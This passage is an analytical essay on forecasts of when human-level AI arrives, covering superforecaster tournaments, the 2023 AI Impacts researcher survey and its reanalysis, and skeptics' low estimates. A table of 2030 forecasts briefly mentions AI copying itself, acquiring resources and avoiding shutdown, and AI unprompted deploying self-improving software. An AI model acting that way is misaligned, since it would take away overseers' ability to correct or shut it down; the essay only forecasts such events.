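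An indirect method gives much higher figures. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had built a model that uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then estimates when someone could afford it. XPT participants forecast some of the inputs, such as the price of computing power and the largest sum anyone would spend on training. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 3% chance that enough computing power is affordable by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 35% by 2070. Cotra's own inputs had given 8% by 2030 and 46% by 2050. But the superforecasters never endorsed the rest of the model, and their direct answer of 3.8% by 2070 suggests that many would have disagreed with it, even allowing for the different definition of transformative AI.

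These contradictions matter a good deal for 2070 and much less for the mid-2030s. If we spread the survey's 13% over 2022 to 2070 at a constant yearly chance, the probability by the end of 2036 is about 4%. If the yearly chance starts at zero and climbs steadily, that probability is only about 1%.

### The teams' reasons

Each team summarized its discussions, and Hadshar quotes the summaries at length. One team attributed its main disagreement to how much history members considered. Those who forecast early dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who forecast late dates looked back over about 75 years of AI, in which many optimistic predictions had failed.

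Participants who argued for early dates relied on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs, only bigger versions of existing systems. One team thought that a system could pass the Turing test part of the question within a decade if language models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Another said that a system might pass the whole advanced AI test in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because AI research had repeatedly reached milestones earlier than expected. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could do many tasks, suggested that generality was less of an obstacle than people had thought. Some participants added that war could set off an AI arms race, or that quantum computers could supply far more computing power.

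Most of the arguments for late dates were about what might stop this progress. Several teams doubted that deep learning, the method behind all these systems, could reach AGI without new ideas. Earlier methods had also advanced quickly before reaching their limits, and one team observed that nobody can tell during rapid progress where it will level off. Others thought that training data would run out, since most human behavior has never been digitized, or that spending could not keep growing at its recent pace. One summary cited Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that even the best systems were still highly specialized. Teams also listed events that might interrupt the research, including regulation, recessions, sabotage and a catastrophe unrelated to AI. One team raised the possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators would block AGI.

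Many of these arguments support a late median date for AGI better than they support a probability of only 1% by 2030. If AGI needs a breakthrough, its date depends on when the breakthrough comes, and a team that made this argument also said that scientific breakthroughs are extremely difficult to predict. A skeptic can answer that AGI may need several breakthroughs, that even a quick one would take years to turn into a working system, and that eight years is a short time for all of this. But that argument gets weaker with each additional decade, which fits the steep rise in the superforecasters' probability from 1% by 2030 to 20.5% by 2050. Another team worried that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

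The teams had also read other people's forecasts. One summary lists Karnofsky's later estimates of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, along with Davidson's estimates. Others mention the AI Impacts survey and Cotra, who had recently moved to earlier dates. Superforecasters who gave lower numbers had at least considered these figures, which makes their forecasts more informative. Skeptical participants discounted Metaculus for what they saw as an optimistic bias, and dismissed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions because some of his earlier ones had failed.

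### Skeptics and worriers in 2023

After the tournament, critics suggested that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments about AI. The institute tested this with its 2023 debate between "AI skeptics" and "AI concerned" participants. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the skeptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 during the XPT, and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group came mainly from recommendations by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

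By the end, each group could summarize the other's case well, but their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 100. Lack of attention therefore doesn't explain the skeptics' views well, although people who volunteered for 80 hours of debate may have thought about AI more carefully than the average superforecaster.

Even the skeptics gave a 90% chance of "powerful AI" by 2100, but the project did not ask them for the chance by 2035 or 2040. If the yearly chance were constant from 2023, their forecast would imply about a one-third chance by 2036, but the skeptics did not give that figure. They could have expected almost no chance before 2050, and their arguments suggest that they expected most of the chance to come late. They thought that AI still needed fundamental breakthroughs, that developers underestimate how long new technology takes, and that robotics would lag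 behind. The test for powerful AI could also add a delay, because it required more than 60% of a panel of American economists to agree that AI had passed the threshold.

The best evidence of what the skeptics expected soon is in their answers about 2030. The table shows a selection of the median forecasts.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI solves novel math problems | 20% | 10% |
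| US economic growth averages over 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% |
| AI alone writes five review articles in good journals and five top-ten apps | 5% | 20% |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car | 5% | 20% |
| AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software | 2% | 10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 1% | 25% |

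The skeptics were twice as optimistic as the concerned group about AI in mathematics, but they gave much lower probabilities to AI acting on its own, working with physical objects or changing the economy.

The two groups also disagreed about longer periods. The median skeptic gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, and the median concerned participant gave 43%. The highest answer among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. The skeptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for reasons such as cost or deliberate restraint, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

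When asked why powerful AI would not quickly take over, skeptics pointed to self-driving cars, which handled most situations long before they could handle all of them. They argued that even AI that could do 95% of cognitive tasks might fail at many important ones, and that machines would still need bodies to control physical resources. The concerned participants replied that AI could act through people and computer networks. They also expected human-level AI to speed up research toward better-than-human AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, suggests that the two groups may have agreed on the definition of powerful AI while imagining very different amounts of progress behind it.

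The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the skeptical and concerned groups closer together. The best question was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of that expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators find no such ability and the concerned participants lower their estimates a little. If evaluators do find it, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

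## 2023 and 2024: the largest survey of AI researchers and its reanalysis

When the tournament closed in October 2022, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030. A year later, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers for the third time. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that by 2027 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. At face value, the researchers thought a stricter event was ten times as likely, by a deadline three years earlier.

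Some of that gap probably comes from what the researchers had seen since ChatGPT. But the 10% also depends on how AI Impacts worded its questions and combined the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw data and shows how much the results change under other reasonable choices.

### The October 2023 survey

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found email addresses for 92% of these researchers, 20,066 in all, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In a pilot, the team offered payment to about a thousand people and nothing to another thousand. Payment raised the response rate, so the team offered every participant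 $50. In the end, 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses, answered at least one question.

Each person saw a randomly chosen set of questions. On the timing of human-level AI, 1,714 people answered about HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. About half, also chosen at random, estimated the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves to these answers and published the mean of the curves as the forecast.

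| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023. The 10% date moved by only two years in those fourteen months, from 2029 to 2027, but the wait for each date, measured from the time of the survey, shrank by roughly 40%. The wait for a 10% chance fell from about seven years to four, and the wait for a 50% chance fell from 38 years to 24.

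A change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but researchers who had published at those two conferences made up 58% of the 2023 respondents and gave much the same answers as everyone else. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved far less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, researchers gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average date became one year earlier. They already expected AI to do most of these tasks soon, so the dates had less room to move. Still, the researchers do not seem to have based their new HLMI date on their forecasts for individual tasks.

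The study came out as a preprint in January 2024, when VentureBeat reported a 10% chance "in just three years", and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. As of December 2026, HLMI in this strict sense has not arrived, with the start of 2027 less than four weeks away and its end about a year off. The published curve puts the chance at 20% by 2031. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the elapsed time alone lowers that figure to about 11% (0.10/0.90), though anyone updating the forecast would also want to count three years of rapid progress, which would raise it.

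### Asking for a year or asking for a chance

The table shows the answers respondents typed in when AI Impacts asked about HLMI, as Adamczewski reports them. The middle 70% of the answers fall between the 15th and 85th percentiles.

| Question about HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
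| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Respondents asked for the year when the probability would reach 10% gave a median answer of 2028, five years ahead, while those asked for the probability within ten years, by 2033, gave a median answer of 10%. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, and each group had hundreds of members, so the difference must come almost entirely from the wording.

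The same factor of two appears elsewhere in the table. The median answer reaches a 50% chance after 20 years in one version and after 40 in the other. (Grace and colleagues, using their fitted curves, get 17 years and 34.) The gap is the same among more cautious respondents. A person who expected HLMI later than about 85% of the group reached a 10% chance after 20 years when naming years, and after 40 when naming probabilities. The survey's figure for the researchers who most doubted that HLMI was near is therefore 10% by 2043 when they named years and 4% when they named probabilities.

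Nobody knows exactly why the wording matters so much. Respondents with no settled opinion may fill three blanks with a low, a middling and a high number, whatever the question is. Asking for the year of a 10% chance may also push people to name a fairly early year, because the question presupposes that the chance will get that high. Respondents could instead enter an enormous number, and some did, which is why the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years.

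The problem extends beyond HLMI. About 85% of the people who named a year thought machines would have an even chance of taking over the job of retail salesperson by 2043. Among the people who gave a probability for 2043, the median was 50%. A typical member of the second group would therefore have been one of the more cautious people in the first.

Researchers' forecasts had moved earlier since 2022 under either wording. Even the later of the two HLMI forecasts put an even chance 34 years away, compared with the 37 years still left on the combined forecast from 2022. But the wording still changes when the typical researcher reaches 10% by five years, which is a lot when that date is only five or ten years away.

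Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if seemingly unimportant changes of wording have large effects, even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth. Adamczewski notes that a purist could go further and say that expert opinion on the date is undefined or unstable. That is a fair description of any single number taken from the survey, but it seems a bit too strong for the survey as a whole, since almost every way of reading the HLMI answers gives early arrival a non-negligible probability.

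### Every task or every occupation

Respondents who answered about occupations were far more skeptical. Their median chance of FAOL was 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Those who gave years instead of probabilities put a 10% chance at 40 years away and a 50% chance at 70 years away.

Machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job, so the 69-year gap between the two published medians is hard to defend as a considered opinion. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, so people who expected a catastrophe should have given later dates for FAOL. But this would explain most of the gap only if they thought such a disruption was very likely and would last a very long time.

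The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI respondents had no such prompt, and may have read "every task" as something closer to "most of the tasks I can think of". If so, the later dates come from people who took "every" more seriously, which favors the skeptics. But thinking about one occupation that is hard to automate may also have made people too pessimistic.

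Sarma and colleagues also attribute the later dates to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This misreads the question, because AI Impacts told both groups to consider only whether the machines could be built. Some respondents may have misread it the same way, which would have made their dates later.

Grace and colleagues also made an estimate that uses neither definition. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At the same pace, the median area would cover the rest in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years in the published HLMI forecast than to the 93 years for FAOL. But AI would match people at everything only when the slowest area reached human level, and it is hard to infer that date from the median. Any acceleration would bring the date closer.

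Readers have mostly heard about the HLMI result. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint. Seven gave a date from either question, six of them only for HLMI and one for both. The sample is small and informal, but it is consistent with how widely "10% by 2027" has been repeated and how seldom the same study's 10% by 2037 for FAOL is mentioned.

### Averaging people who disagree

The published curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027, earlier than the median respondent's 10% point in either version of the question (2028 or 2033). This is because Grace and colleagues averaged the responses, as in the 2016 survey, so a confident minority has a large effect on the curve.

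Respondents gave a median chance of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for HLMI within ten years. At least 15% of them said 50% or more, so this group accounts for at least 7.5 of the mean's 18.3 percentage points. For FAOL within ten years, the median was 0% and the mean was 6%, so at least half of the respondents answered 0% and the rest averaged 12% or more.

Adamczewski compared the two methods for HLMI, FAOL and four individual occupations, and found the same pattern each time. The mean is higher than the median in the early years because a confident minority pulls it up, and lower in later years because a doubtful minority holds it down. With data like these, taking the mean makes both an early arrival and a very late one look more likely. A 10% date taken from the published curve comes from the part that the most confident researchers influence most.

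Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be useless, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The median wait for a 10% chance of FAOL was 40 years, but the mean was about 508,000 years.

Another method, which some forecasting researchers recommend, is to average odds instead of probabilities. Take two forecasters who give an event a 1% and a 10% chance. The ordinary mean is 5.5%. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the combined odds are

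√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 1/29.8

and turning the odds back into a probability gives 1/(1 + 29.8), or about 3.2%.

The two methods differ more when a forecaster is very sure. If the more skeptical forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop is an improvement if the 0.1% reflects real knowledge, most of which the ordinary mean discards, but if the forecaster is merely overconfident, the geometric mean gives that estimate far too much weight.

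Adamczewski could not use this method on the survey because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% means odds of zero, and a single zero makes the whole product zero, however likely the other respondents think the event is. Extreme answers can be replaced with milder ones, but then the result depends on the cutoff. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean roughly matches the ordinary mean if every answer below about 10% counts as 10% and every answer above about 90% counts as 90%. He considers that a drastic adjustment, especially because AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

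I don't think the data can settle which method is right, but the methods answer somewhat different questions.

The median is the typical researcher's forecast. The mean is the probability you would get, on average, if you picked a researcher at random and adopted their forecast. Using the mean is sensible for someone who doesn't know which researchers are right and would be badly hurt by ignoring a minority that turned out to be right.

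### The chance by 2033

The people who gave probabilities all answered for the ten years to October 2033. Their answers give four different figures for that date.

| Event by 2033 | Median answer | Mean answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 10% | 18.3% |
| FAOL | 0% | 6.0% |

A journalist could accurately report that researchers put the chance of machines outperforming people at everything by 2033 at 0%, 6%, 10% or 18%. Taking the mean with the two questions weighted equally would add a fifth figure, 12%.

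These figures leave out the people who named years, and including them widens the range further. The median respondent in that group gave HLMI a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within 20. A straight line between those points gives about 23% by 2033. The published curve, which combines both versions, reaches 20% by 2031, so it must be higher by 2033.

The two medians in the table have the advantage of being answers that respondents gave directly, with no averaging or curve fitting. The median for FAOL is 0%, but few people who typed a zero can have meant that the event was strictly impossible. Many had probably rounded down from a fraction of a percent, and some may have rounded down from more.

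The superforecasters' implied probability of 3 to 7% for AGI by the mid-2030s falls inside this range. The tenfold gap between the two groups' headline numbers therefore exaggerates their disagreement. The headline comparison is between the superforecasters' median and the researchers' mean, and it uses the more optimistic of the researchers' answers to two questions.

### One curve for both questions

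Adamczewski thinks most people will remember only one result from a survey, so whoever publishes it should choose that result carefully. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each question equal weight, and took the median. The pooled curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches 20% seventeen years earlier, by 2031.

An obvious objection to mixing the two questions is that the pooled curve describes neither event if the definitions refer to different ones. If they refer to the same event, at least one set of answers is badly wrong, and a compromise between them may be wrong too. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues had already mixed people who named years with people who named probabilities, even though those groups also differed by a factor of two. Refusing to pool at all would mean publishing four curves. That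 is a good argument for consistency, but a reader interested in the next ten years may well prefer the four separate figures.

He also replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass exactly through each person's three points. Some of the original fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. Grace and colleagues had chosen each curve to minimize the squared errors in probability, which counts a ten-point miss near 100% the same as one near 50%. In odds, this respondent's 9 to 1 had become several thousand to 1. The better curves hardly changed the combined forecast, even though the worst of the original fits always missed the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point, and errors at the 10% point affect the early dates.

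Adamczewski has high confidence that the exact curves are an improvement, moderate confidence in pooling tasks with occupations, and very low confidence in using the median. He picked the median mainly for convenience, since taking the median of the years or of the probabilities gives the same curve, which leaves one less choice to make. The switch to the median has a large effect on the numbers, so his 20% by 2048 is no more authoritative than the published 10% by 2027, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

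Of his changes, he is most sure about showing how much the researchers disagree. In the pooled answers on automation by 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. The narrow band around the curve in the original paper's chart showed only how precisely the survey had measured the mean, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

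Researchers' forecasts for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 form two large clusters, one close to 0% and the other close to 100%, so a combined figure of around 40% for those years would match few individual forecasts. The forecasts for HLMI are more evenly spread.

AI Impacts announced the reanalysis on its blog in December 2024 and, according to Adamczewski, plans to use his code for future surveys.

### The people who did not answer

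All of these figures come from the 15% who replied. If the other 85% had all answered 0%, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years would have been under 3% instead of 18.3%. Nothing suggests a bias anywhere near that large, but the results represent the whole field only if those who didn't reply think much like those who did.

In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) defends the survey against this and other criticisms. She argues that a 15% response rate is normal. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but larger mailings had lower rates, and around 10% is expected for mailings to more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have chosen whether to take part based on their opinions about risk. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, and the average question was answered by 96% of the people who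 saw it, contrary to some critics' belief that respondents had skipped questions or given up in annoyance. Some results are based on few responses because the survey assigned questions at random.

Much of Grace's defense concerns a different result, the median 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about how AI Impacts framed its questions and about its links to effective altruism. Grace told the magazine that the organization's beliefs were "more all over the place than people think". Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% as everyone else. That is a good reply on extinction, but it doesn't show that the dates are free of bias, because someone could answer the survey out of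 excitement about AGI and give an early date without worrying about extinction.

The best evidence of response bias suggests that a more representative sample would have given slightly earlier dates. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI sooner, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average author. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also underrepresented, responding at 69% of the average rate, but seniority had made no clear difference to the dates in the 2016 survey.

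Some researchers still refuse on principle, as Dreyfus did in 2012–13. In a later survey, AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have, such as helping the campaign to slow AI down or drawing attention away from present-day problems. Twelve responses are too few to show how common such objections are.

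The survey's funding has also raised suspicion, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it and both support work on AI risk. Grace answers that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder. She adds that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias.

She concedes that researchers' predictions are inconsistent across wordings and differ so widely that most must be inaccurate. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates, but argues that rough estimates from informed people are still better than the unstated guesses policymakers would otherwise rely on. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues cite this as a sign that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It also means that more than nine in ten were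 making forecasts about a subject they had not studied closely, much as Karnofsky had suspected of earlier surveys.

### Newer surveys

The 2023 survey is no longer the largest. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the attitudes of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Grace considers its methods weaker, mainly because only 4% of the people contacted responded and the team apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

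AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared by December 2026. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. It is unclear whether AI Impacts was involved. The most recent published forecasts from the AI Impacts surveys are therefore still those that researchers gave in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

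## 2023 to 2026: skeptics who put the chance near zero or decline to give one

Many of the surveyed researchers who answered 0% for full automation of labor were probably rounding. But a few skeptics have deliberately chosen a figure near zero and defended it in public. Others decline to give a figure, usually because they think the question is bad. Both groups are exceptions to the claim that even skeptics now give human-level AI a real chance of arriving within a decade.

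### Ten steps to 0.4%

The most detailed calculation came from an essay contest that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) put the chance at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had won prize money in the XPT.

They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to be under $25 an hour. This definition excludes superhuman AI that costs too much and cheap AI with serious gaps. They expected spectacular progress in AI by 2043 and thought transformative AGI was much more likely after that date.

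They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last column shows the running product of these estimates.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
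| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

None of the ten estimates is extreme. Sanders said that the product was tiny because of uncertainty about each step, and that people who thought AGI likely were making the confident claims. The estimates average 58%, and they would have to average about 79% (the tenth root of 0.1) for the product to reach 10%.

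The result looks less unusual next to answers to the most similar survey question. In October 2023, the median AI researcher who gave probabilities for full automation of labor put it at 2% by 2043, which is five times the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave but still very low.

### Objections to the multiplication

The essay multiplies the probabilities of several steps, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying such conditional probabilities is valid even when the steps are correlated. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, assumed a world already well on its way to AGI, and they said their estimate would have been much lower without that assumption. In a long argument about the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers objected that the steps are correlated and wrongly claimed that probabilities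 can be multiplied only if they are independent.

It is hard, though, to estimate each step consistently as if the earlier ones had already happened. The paper started from roughly a 10% chance of a severe depression in twenty years. One commenter replied that a depression should be far less likely than it has been historically if AI already did a fifth of today's tasks. People who try to imagine a very different world tend to keep too much of the present one, and they can repeat that mistake in each of the ten steps.

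The five derailments are also logically odd. If the first five steps have all happened by 2043, transformative AGI exists, and no war can have prevented it. The numbers make sense only if the first five steps assume a world where nothing goes badly wrong, and Sanders confirmed that this was roughly the intended meaning. Even deleting all five derailments only raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1.1%.

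Other commenters cited what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. If you split any outcome into enough stages and give each a reasonable-sounding probability, the product will be tiny, even for things that have actually happened. Five more stages at 90% each would lower the 0.4% estimate to 0.24%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already conceded that a framework with ten multiplications is almost bound to give low odds. But they argued that they had described the steps generally enough to cover any plausible route to AGI, and asked critics to say which route they had missed.

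The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a sufficiently capable AI can get by with clumsy robots. He compared the calculation to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average. That chance is one half, but requiring each of the five to be above average gives 1 in 32. Careful conditional probabilities don't fix this, because multiplying them still gives the chance that every condition is met, rather than the chance of human-level AI.

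I think this objection is the most damaging, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for some of it. Their 16% for running costs averages over a wide range of possible computing needs. But they centered that range on an estimate for the brain of about a million arithmetic operations for each signal crossing a synapse. Christiano pointed out that, by this standard, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Sanders said he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower the estimate a bit. He reckoned that lowering it ten- to a hundredfold would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

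That would bring the final figure to between 0.6% and 0.9%. Sanders was also open to a higher number for fast learning, and doubling that step as well would give at most 1.8%. The estimate therefore stays low even after quite large changes to its inputs. To argue for 10% or 20% by 2043, a critic has to reject the structure of the calculation, as Christiano did.

Christiano and Sanders agreed that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. Christiano expected that AI capable of doing research would speed up everything else on the list, including robots. Sanders thought that automating half the work at OpenAI, which then had about 400 employees, would be like having 800. He thought this would be useful but not revolutionary, because the company would still be short of chips for its experiments.

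### One in ten thousand

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the same forum, has given much lower probabilities. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (October 2025), she wrote that there was "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years, meaning well under 0.1%. Three weeks later, in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), she said that her best guess for the end of 2032 might be less than 1 in 10,000. She added that she had been tempted to raise it toward other people's forecasts but thought that would be bad practice. In 2026, a comment on the forum put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at "much less than 1 in 10,000", in reply to a post warning of a 10% chance that year.

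Under her demanding definition, AGI must match people in reliability, handling new situations and having original ideas, and must learn from as few examples as they do.

Most of her case rests on that last requirement. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, learned first from a large collection of human games and then from 60,000 years of simulated play. A person who played sixteen hours a day from birth and turned professional at 35 would have had 23 years of practice, so humans learn the game over 2,500 times faster. Bouchard thinks companies can't make up the difference by giving AI 2,500 times more experience, which is the usual reply. For example, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist to train on. She also cites a calculation by Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) by the same factor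 as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

Bouchard therefore thought AI needed a new method, and that nobody knew what it was. Even if someone found it soon, she thought it extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working AGI in seven years. One commenter asked her to imagine hearing in 2018 that an obscure approach would, within seven years, lead to AI that passed PhD exams and solved olympiad mathematics. She would have called that absurd, the commenter argued, yet it happened. Bouchard answered that those seven years had still not produced AGI, and that believers in language models themselves expected AGI to take another two to seven. Her answer is a fair reply to anyone who expects AGI by 2032, but a weaker defense of her 1 in 10,000 estimate, because the commenter had asked only for wider error bars.

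She also argued that benchmarks, unlike real jobs, mostly contain tasks that software can grade. Studies of real work found disappointing gains. One study of customer support found mixed results, and the evaluation group METR found that an AI assistant slowed programmers down by 19%. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, kept failing, and she did not expect them to improve quickly.

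### What 2026 did to the evidence

Some of the skeptics' evidence is now out of date. In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models, after trillions of words, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a counterexample, an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

Her prediction about agents has failed too. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, so her complaint about grading still applies.

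She had also suggested trying AI on a video game it had never seen, and was sure it would fail. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments, is close to that test. The best models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results from the benchmark's makers that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same model scored 95.8% on the earlier ARC-AGI-2. Bouchard had said in 2025 that a score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2 would not amount to AGI but would be a sign of progress, or at least that the test's designers meant it as one.

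Her economic evidence has held up better. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The 19% slowdown, however, concerns the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026. None of these results shows AI learning a whole profession from as little experience as a person needs, which her definition requires.

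Bouchard does not seem to have changed her mind. In October 2026 she published a post called *The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI*.

### How much evidence 1 in 10,000 needs

Bouchard at first likened the chance of AGI to that of a third-party candidate winning the US presidency, which she took to be about 1 in 1,000. Then she learned that the website FiveThirtyEight had given the independent Evan McMullin a 1 in 5,000 chance in 2016, and she changed her figure for AGI to match. A commenter objected that a fact about an election shouldn't make AGI five times less likely. She replied that her opinion of AGI hadn't changed, only the number expressing it, and that any precision in forecasting AGI is an illusion. Her figures are best read as meaning "I am very sure", and the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 probably carries little information.

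Taken literally, a 1 in 10,000 chance over ten years does not match what Bouchard believes. It is about 1 in 100,000 a year, and if the yearly chance stayed there, the median date for AGI would be about 69,000 years away. Bouchard thinks that researchers will eventually find what is missing, but that nobody knows how long that will take, and it might be much longer than a century.

But "nobody knows" supports a larger number than hers. Suppose AGI needs one great discovery, equally likely to come in any year if it hasn't come already, with even odds of coming within a century. The chance of it coming in the next seven years is

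1 − 0.5^(7/100) ≈ 4.7%

Getting from there to 1 in 10,000 requires the chance of turning the discovery into a finished AGI before the seven years end to be about 1 in 470. It is hard to justify odds that low with an argument about how long engineering usually takes.

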